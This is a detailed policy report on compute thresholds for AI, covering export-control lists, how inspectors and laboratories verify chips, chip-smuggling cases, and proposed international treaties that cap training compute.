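*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces the computing needed to run a model by about a factor of 10. By that estimate, a developer who trained with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ could make up the difference by spending roughly 3 to 10 times as much computing on each answer. An intelligence service that wanted to break into twenty networks could afford this, even though it would be ruinous for a free chatbot with millions of users. However,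 a weak model will still fail at some problems no matter how long it runs.

Developers also shift effort between stages of training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5, the older and weaker model.

A list could also count the computing used to run models, but that amount is unknown when training finishes and varies between customers. Barnett suggests that very heavy use might still need large clusters, in which case a limit on clusters would cover some of what a limit on training misses.

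### Following the danger or the frontier

The threshold has to fall to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, and as it falls it applies to more ordinary users. If it fell tenfold each year, a rule that applies to a few large companies today would apply within three years to any university department with 32 H100s.

If the aim is to cover only the strongest models, the threshold has to rise. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that kept pace would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years. If training methods became 3 times more efficient each year, matching the original capability would by then take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio between the new limit and the compute needed would be 225, or 2,500 if methods became 10 times more efficient each year. Developers could train models with any amount of compute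 between those two figures without a licence, even though the models would be at least as capable as the ones the list originally covered.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That would spare many developers these duties, but it would also exempt models that lawmakers thought risky when they wrote the law and that are now cheaper to train.

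The right policy depends on the threat. A government that fears being overtaken by a rival should move its threshold with the frontier, but one that fears a model able to help design a pathogen should keep its threshold at a fixed level of capability, because the pathogen does not become safer when better models appear. A single number cannot serve both purposes for more than a year or two.

### Ways of keeping a list current

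The simplest remedy is a scheduled review. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several proposals, including a yearly meeting of treaty members in Geneva and revisions as often as every couple of months. Just before a yearly review, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 3 or 10, depending on the rate of progress. With a review every two months, the gap would be only 20 to 50 per cent, but companies would struggle to plan training runs if the rule might change partway through. A review must also lead to a decision. The Novichok amendment took effect twenty-seven months after the Salisbury attack, long enough for a compute threshold to drift by a factor of 12 to 180.

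A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Epoch AI's median forecast is that only 11 new models would meet that threshold in 2030, so the workload would stay manageable. But a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. One company's training run could also change every other company's obligations. If the largest run went from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would drop off the list even though it was no less dangerous than before.

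Lawmakers can instead let a technical body set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give three examples: the EU AI Office, the US commerce secretary under President Biden's 2023 order, and a state agency under a California bill that the governor vetoed. Such a body can act faster than a legislature and can see confidential data. It still needs instructions about whether the threshold should track danger or the most advanced models. Ansari notes that the EU's law allows updates but gives no formula for them.

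A sunset clause ends a control on a fixed date unless officials renew it. The temporary 0Y521 entries in the US list work this way and normally last one year. A sunset clause puts the burden on those who want to keep a control, and it would have removed some of the outdated computer limits of the 1990s. It works badly in a body that decides by consensus. Any member can already block changes to a permanent entry, and a sunset clause would also let any member end the control by refusing to renew it.

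Drafters can also combine several measures, though each added threshold needs its own revisions. President Biden's order covered computing clusters only if they exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and a network speed of 100 gigabits per second. This spares ordinary equipment that is high on only one measure, but a company can avoid such a rule by keeping its product below one of the thresholds, as Nvidia did with the A800. For models, Scholefield and colleagues discuss adding the design of the model, the number of parameters and the quality of the training data. They report objections that design is hard to quantify, that parameter counts largely duplicate training compute, and that data quality has no objective measure.

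### Wassenaar after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main test case for reviewing control lists on a schedule and by consensus. Government experts discuss proposals over the year leading up to the plenary, which is normally in December. Even when every government cooperates, a new entry can take two years to go from first proposal to national law.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the other members have found it much harder to add new technologies, because Russia can veto controls that are partly aimed at it. The plenary still agrees on some changes, as it did in December 2025.

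Like-minded governments responded by adding the blocked entries to their national lists. Spain did this in 2023, and Britain, France and Canada followed in 2024. Several used the same test for quantum computers, which starts at 34 working qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with a very low error rate. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and certain 3D printers. It also created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt the same entries.

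The European Commission went further in September 2025 and proposed an EU-wide list that included items the international regimes had failed to agree on because some members objected. The list took effect that November. Until then, an exporter in Spain could need a licence for a machine that a competitor elsewhere in the EU could export without one.

In 2026 there are two layers of controls, the common Wassenaar lists and newer entries that only some members have adopted. The US limits on AI chips, set out in entry 3A090, belong to neither. The United States wrote them alone and applies them abroad mainly by claiming jurisdiction over chips made with American technology.

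A smaller group can move faster, and if it includes all the important suppliers, it loses little by leaving others out. The Netherlands and Japan matter far more to a control on lithography scanners than most of Wassenaar's 42 members. A smaller group is less effective for goods that many countries make, because a supplier outside the group can take the sale. It also doesn't solve the problem of speed, because each government still has to change its own law.

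### The case for a short-lived list

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last report in a series on chips with built-in enforcement, responds to the objection that better methods make compute limits pointless. It argues that the same methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker actors catch up. On this view, a list only has to cover the frontier as it moves, and governments should expect to renegotiate it continually.

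The argument is plausible for hacking, where a developer can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before rivals have a similar model. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a laboratory may design a vaccine quickly, but producing and distributing it takes much longer. The argument also depends on the leading developers sharing their defences.

The time gained is easy to estimate. If a control leaves a rival with only 1/k of the computing needed for a capability, the rival has to wait until better methods close the gap:

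delay in years = log k ÷ log g

If better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a rival with a tenth of the necessary computing would wait about 2.1 years before it had enough. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the wait would be one year. A rival with a hundredth of the necessary computing would wait about 4.2 years in the first case and 2 years in the second. The waits would be longer if the methods were kept secret, and shorter if the rival obtained smuggled chips or stolen weights.

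A year's delay may be enough for hospitals and power companies to fix the flaws that the newest models can find, if somebody organises the work. The delay is worth much less if governments treat the control list as the solution. Most of the licensing work also comes later than the benefit. In Epoch AI's median forecast, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers about 30 models at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, by which time developers could reach the original capability with far less computing. A government that adopted such a limit with a two-year sunset clause would get most of the delay and avoid most of the licensing work.

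## What an inspector or customs officer can measure

A technical limit is of little use unless someone other than the seller can check it. A customs officer who opens a crate of servers cannot measure total processing performance (TPP), but can count the machines, read the model names and serial numbers, and compare them with the shipment details that the exporter filed electronically. BIS and US customs can both see these filings (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The officer can look up the published specifications of a well-known chip such as the H100, but for an unfamiliar chip has to trust the exporter or send a sample to a laboratory.

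| Property | Who can measure it | Access | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | The manufacturer or a laboratory | Design data, or a working chip | Exactly from design data; a speed test gives only a minimum |
| Chip area | A laboratory | An opened package | To within about 1 per cent |
| Memory bandwidth | The owner or a laboratory | A working chip | A test gives a minimum, usually fairly close to the rated figure |
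| Technology node | The factory or a teardown laboratory | Production records, or a chip to cut open | Transistor type with near certainty; node name open to argument |
| Number of chips in a building | An inspector | Entry and a list of serial numbers | Well |
| Training compute | The developer; a cloud provider roughly | Training logs or billing records | Well for the developer, much less so for anyone else |
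| Identity of a cloud customer | The cloud provider | Contracts and company registers | Only as well as the records allow |

### Measuring the chip itself

Peak performance is calculated rather than measured. The H100 has 528 units that multiply blocks of numbers, and each does 1,024 multiply-accumulate computations per cycle at 8 bits. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, and counting two operations for each computation, that comes to 1,979 trillion operations per second. A test program seldom reaches this speed, because the chip has to wait for data and slows down when it gets hot. The technical notes to 3A090 avoid this problem by basing the calculation on the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in its literature (BIS, 2023).

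Chip area is easier to measure once a technician has opened the package. An error of 0.1 mm on each side of a die 25 mm square changes the area by 0.8 per cent. That is less than the margin of even the L20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below a density limit and which is about 2 per cent under it. However, the rule counts only dies with non-planar transistors, and a laboratory has to cut up the chip to check for them. The same examination reveals most of what an outsider can learn about the technology node. Because it destroys the sample, it can help settle a dispute but is unsuitable for routine checks at a port.

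### The laboratory test of January 2026

Exporters who want case-by-case review for chips like the H200 must have samples from every shipment tested by an independent laboratory. Under the BIS rule, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the exporter or the customer. It chooses the samples itself. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory.

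The policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips made abroad must therefore enter the country first and incur the 25 per cent tariff, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

The laboratory has to confirm that four figures are "at or below" those in the licence application: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory inside the package. If a chip runs faster than its declared figure, the declaration is wrong. A chip that passes may still exceed the rule's limit, because it may not reach its theoretical performance in the test. For example, a chip with a theoretical TPP of 24,000 that sustains 80 per cent of it would measure 19,200, which is below the limit of 21,000. To rule this out, the laboratory would also need the number of working units on the chip and the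 chip's highest clock speed. The rule does not specify which method laboratories should use.

It also doesn't specify whether a performance cap set in firmware counts. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's hardware, can hold a chip below the speed its circuits allow. A laboratory that tests the chip as shipped would measure the capped speed and could pass the chip. But TPP is defined as a theoretical peak, which suggests that a cap somebody could later lift should not count. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, so BIS should at least learn of a new cap on an existing model.

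It makes sense to distinguish permanent caps from reversible ones. In 2021 Nvidia used software to slow cryptocurrency mining on a gaming card, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A chip whose manufacturer has permanently disabled some of its circuits is much more like a slower chip than one limited by software. BIS could settle how to treat caps by adding a sentence to the rule.

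BIS announced that the test would verify a chip's "performance and security", but the rule describes no security test for the laboratory to run. A laboratory in the United States also cannot find out where a chip is a year after it leaves.

### Counting chips, computing and customers

An inspector inside a data centre can count the racks and check a random sample of serial numbers. For stronger evidence, the inspector can have a chip switched on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key. But a count is of little use without a record of how many chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not current stock. BIS requires inventory logs from data centres it has approved in advance, but its general record-keeping rules do not mention such logs.

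Training compute is much harder for an outsider to check. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them. A cloud provider can make its own estimate:

compute = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits. If the chips run at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak, the total is between 2.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.9 × 10²⁴. The provider knows the number of chips and hours from its billing records, so most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. The November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP applies to the capacity a customer can use. It is easier to check because the provider only has to know which chips it has made available.

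Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Any training threshold set today would probably be badly out of date by then.

Nobody can measure a cloud customer's identity with an instrument. To carry out the ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires, a provider can read a contract and search company registers, but the result depends on how complete the registers are and how thoroughly the provider searches.

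### Evidence of diversion

Controlled chips have reached China illegally, but nobody has a reliable total. The Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under President Trump had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, but it did not say how many chips were involved.

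*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) describes a single case involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty. Another defendant signed a plea agreement in September. If we roughly assume that an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000, that sum would buy 50,000 to 67,000 chips, more than the 32,500 H100s that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

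On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants conspired to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, and its customers. Farrell reports an allegation that Megaspeed received more than 1,000 servers, some containing chips from the same generation as the B200. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed's former head, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

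The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The United States put the company on its trade blacklist 17 months later.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He was less sure about Megaspeed. His written statement to the House two days earlier had said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", but the Senate version said only that he had not believed it was doing so (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). If the manufacturer cannot say where its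 chips went, a customs officer has little chance of knowing. The hard part of these cases was establishing where the chips were. The public accounts contain no dispute over whether they were on the control list.

### Checks on location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS could carry them out itself or leave some to exporters and independent auditors, though it has no system yet for accrediting auditors. BIS would probably need their help, because its budget is small and its technology is outdated. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in 2027.

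Location checks establish whether chips are still where the exporter said they would be. Inspectors can visit, or watch over a video link, which is cheaper but less reliable. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. It would first need a register of chips and their owners. If 10 per cent of a company's chips were missing, 22 random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, BIS would need about 230 requests for the same chance.

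A trusted server can also help check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with its built-in key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds should be no more than 500 km away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since ordinary network delays could explain it. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

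User checks take place mainly before a sale. The exporter collects the buyer's ownership records, the names of its directors and the address where it will use the chips, then compares them with the government's lists of restricted parties. An auditor can later confirm that the exporter did this properly. These checks can stop a sale, but they do not show where the chips go afterwards.

Use checks compare a customer's stated plans with what is known about its business. For example, a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should prompt questions. Auditors can also add up the computing that a cloud provider supplies to each customer. If a customer uses several providers, those providers would have to share information to calculate the total, as banks do to detect fraud.

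Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, random returns and timed replies as highly effective. They rate checks of export documents and of a customer's line of business low, and the other five checks medium. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and they consider none of the checks impossible to evade. If the ratings are roughly right, the November 2026 rule should be easier to enforce where it requires a licence for a country such as Malaysia than where it exempts a use such as recommending videos.

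### Finding undeclared facilities

An inspector can visit only a building that somebody has identified. Early international nuclear inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which is partly why they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the same weakness to limit AI agreements. They argue that as the amount of computing that matters falls, inspectors will first lose the ability to find undeclared facilities, while they can still monitor declared ones and track new chips.

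Monitoring a declared site does not depend much on the threshold, because inspectors can watch each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them or the memory and machines they require. Finding chips that are already in use is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company. Many of the rest probably belong to small firms that researchers could identify with more work, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

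Researchers may know who owns a chip but not which building it is in. The facilities Epoch AI had located held 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million, though it was looking only for large sites.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, so it is harder to identify. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

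The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The real detection limit could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images. Koopmanschap and Barten also left gaming cards out of their analysis.

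Still, the limit is higher than the thresholds in current rules. The 758 H100s that exceed the November 2026 threshold draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of what satellites reliably detect. Larger training runs will not stay visible for long either. If the computing needed for a given training run falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a run that takes 32,500 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 after about 6 to 13 months. Newer chips that do more computing per watt would shorten that period.

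If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Those chips would not wear out quickly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. Each year of delay therefore adds to the stock of chips that inspectors may later have to find.

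## Tiered compute limits in proposed AI treaties

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would give inspectors a limit to enforce. Most of the drafts sort AI training runs into tiers, much as the chemical schedules sort substances. Developers could do small runs freely and larger ones under supervision, but the largest would be banned. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

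Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, because they fear that nobody could control it. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is a poor basis for a list entry because no inspector could test for it. Their draft agreement therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

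### The proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found compute limits in only four. The table lists those four and an earlier version of one of them. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a "danger threshold", above which a regulator would review each project, and a higher "moratorium threshold", above which only one multinational laboratory could work. Their draft treaty of the same year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, used principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miotti and others later wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to keep the world safe from superintelligence for at least 20 years.

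| Proposal | Supervised training (FLOP) | Forbidden training (FLOP) | Limits on hardware or speed | Duties in the supervised tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | Above the danger threshold | Above 10²⁴ | – | Review by a certified regulator |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁷ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | Licence |
| Aguirre (2023, revised 2025), *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁷ | Reports above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | Registration and reports of computing used |
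| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | Above 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only at declared sites | Approval in advance, with inspection of code and data |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and for Al Ramiah and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss 10²⁵ FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often use, so their figure is a less firm recommendation than the others.

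The physicist Anthony Aguirre adds tiers that do not depend on computing. The developer of a model that is strong in none of autonomy, generality and intelligence has no special duties. If the model is strong in two of them, the developer must register it before training. If it is strong in all three, the developer needs advance approval of a safety plan and, before release, a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an agreed level. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong in generality only, and OpenAI's later model o3 as strong in intelligence. These judgements are reasonable, but competent engineers could easily disagree about them. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies in addition to these tiers because it is easier to check.

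The speed limits are ambiguous. Aguirre applies them to the rate at which a model computes its answers, and equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. These figures are consistent only if one counts 16-bit operations on the H100 and 4-bit operations on the B200. At 16 bits, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 440 B200s. TPP avoids this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length. Aguirre wants a standards body to write a detailed counting rule, which would presumably resolve the ambiguity.

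Aguirre's count of training compute is also unusually broad. For a distilled model, it always includes the compute used to train the teacher, whereas the US entry 4E091 included it only when more than a tenth of the training operations used the teacher's data. The count goes back through every earlier model until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the data. Because language models now write a good deal of the text on the web, on a literal reading a developer who trained a small model on unedited web pages could have to count the compute used to train every model that wrote any of those pages.

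### Training limits in the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the lowest limits and define them in the most detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce them through a technical body with its own director-general.

Training below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches that limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all the training code and data before starting. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. By comparison, an ink factory that declares its thiodiglycol does not need permission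 to use it.

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have fallen in this middle tier. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that also set limits below what countries already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

The draft counts either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching number formats.

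A separate limit covers models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty could withdraw the many that anyone can download. People could keep using these existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that allows about 41 billion tokens, or 0.26 per cent of what Meta originally used, which is ample for adapting the model to a speciality but not enough to rebuild it.

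The definition applies this limit to each run. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would total nearly 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to decide whether to count them as one run. The inspectors would at least know about the runs, because each would be large enough to need approval.

The technical body could also authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These exceptions depend on purpose, so they would raise the same questions as the American exemption for recommender systems.

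### The covered chip cluster

The hardware limit is meant to prevent forbidden runs from being done in secret. Each country would have 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" into declared, monitored facilities. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (a TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes). Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third in the same building would make them a covered cluster.

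The memory test improves on the American chip definitions by covering clusters that have a lot of memory but relatively little computing power. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20 chips, with 96 gigabytes of memory each, would form a covered cluster because they have 1,344 gigabytes in total, although they have only about as much computing power as two H100s.

Chips count as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

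- they are in the same place;
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- their owners have networked them to work on a job together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. But newer training methods need far less bandwidth. Ten owners with 16 H100s each could train a model together over ordinary connections and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days, if the distance between them did not slow the training. The link-speed condition would not cover them, but the third condition would. However, an inspector cannot verify the third condition by examining the hardware, because it depends on what the owners are doing.

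The memory limit also restricts the size of models trained this way. Each site usually holds a full copy of the model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes could handle about 80 billion parameters at most.

The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. The working definition includes graphics processors and any other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues see no sharp line between AI chips and others, so they rely on total capacity. This makes the definition hard to evade but also extends it to gaming hardware. Forty-eight RTX 4090s have a combined TPP of 253,680, just over the limit. On a literal reading, an animation studio with 48 such cards would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. The annex could exempt gaming cards, but that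 would require something like the American marketing test, with the same weaknesses.

A wider category, "advanced computer chips", covers all chips made on a 28 nm or more advanced process, including many used in cars. The draft restricts these only when a member sells them outside the coalition.

### How long 16 H100s would take

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size could not reach the forbidden tier in a practical amount of time. They assume training in 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The second column uses this report's usual assumption of 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed. The last column applies Scher and colleagues' assumption to 12 million TPP, the threshold in the American rule of November 2026.

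| Training limit (FLOP) | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% | 12 million TPP, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 18 days | 3.7 hours |
| 10²³ | 73 days | 183 days | 37 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 5 years | 15 days |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 50 years | 154 days |
| 10²⁷ | 2,000 years | 5,000 years | 42 years |

The American threshold is about 47 times the size of the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. A Chinese company renting just under 12 million TPP abroad could exceed the draft's prohibition threshold in about two weeks, and its provider would not need an American licence for the chips. The American rule is meant to slow one country's developers, while the draft is meant to stop everyone, including American companies that face no limit at home.

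### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

MIRI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about a billion. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore stop a well-funded start-up, while a limit of 10²⁷ would affect only a few of the world's largest companies.

The proposals differ partly because they rest on different views of how close the danger is. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the main argument for a low limit is that nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers can forecast how well a larger version of a model will predict text, but not what it will then be able to do, and the forecasts fail when methods and data improve. MIRI compares the situation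 to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It also expects any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time better methods would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive. MIRI admits that its limit would still be a gamble.

Aguirre gives the cap a more limited purpose, as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AI that is merely as capable as people. Strict legal liability and the tiered safety rules are meant to cover models below the cap. When Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP, no developer had trained a model with that much compute, so the cap would not have taken any existing model off the market.

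The proposals also differ in how much commerce they would give up. Aguirre wants rules that affect only a few large companies and leave room for an enormous AI industry. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies these losses, so a reader who puts the risk much lower will probably find their limit far too strict.

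Miotti's proposed limit rose by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 to 10²⁷ in the later plan. Better training methods would have been a reason to lower it in the meantime. The increase probably has more to do with the commercial market, since a limit of 10²⁴ would have prohibited many of the models companies were selling by then.

The thousandfold difference between limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP may amount to only a few years of progress in training efficiency. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, this would take three years. By then, a fixed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow models far more capable than it was meant to allow.

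### Who may change the numbers

A change to the chemical schedules takes about a year even if nobody objects, but the full conference of members can overrule an objection.

Under the Scher draft, the director-general of the technical body could change the training limits or the cluster size at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, approved it. This procedure is much faster than the chemical one and involves far fewer governments, but either country could veto approval.

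Suppose researchers find a way to train models with a tenth of the computing, and the director-general lowers the limit above which training is forbidden from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If one of the two governments had a valuable run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP under way, it could veto the change, and the old limit would return a month later. An agreement that has to keep lowering its limits needs both governments to consent each time, whereas the chemical treaty has needed only one round of additions since 1997.

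Aguirre would have a new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, adjust the compute limit. After discussions with member states, the agency could lower the limit to offset better methods or raise it if developers could offer strong safety guarantees. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer an expert panel guided by broad tests of capability. The panel would adjust the limit when a model matched the best earlier performance with less computing. They would not let such tests trigger a pause directly, because tests can miss unknown risks, and they would add a large safety margin because the tests are still imprecise. Their method would give the panel some evidence to debate, but developers who wanted to keep a high limit would have a reason to hide their most efficient models.

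### Objections and replies

A low limit restricts people who pose no danger. At MIRI's prices, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $10,000, which many university research groups could afford. Under the draft, they would need written approval from two governments. MIRI replies that hobbyists would not cross the limit by accident, and Scher and colleagues add that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Both points are fair, but a researcher with an ordinary reason to train a model of that size would still need approval. The exceptions might help if the technical body granted them quickly.

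Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to detect, and MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. Satellites reliably detect only sites several hundred times that size. The proposal still keeps the limit low, relying on sales records, whistleblowers and the fact that a forbidden training run would take two years on 16 chips. It also suggests that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight.

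A high limit has the opposite problem. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025 and were growing about fivefold a year, which would take them to 10²⁷ in less than a year and a half. Aguirre's cap may therefore already be close to the frontier, or behind it. Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, perhaps even single chips, and that better methods could make a limit on computing largely irrelevant, but replies that the cap would still give governments time to build a system based on risk or capability.

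The hardest objection to answer is that limits on computing do not affect research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) used a catalogue of past improvements in training methods to estimate how many could still have been discovered under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. If past trends continue, however, the median compute-intensive innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might have more effect by then.

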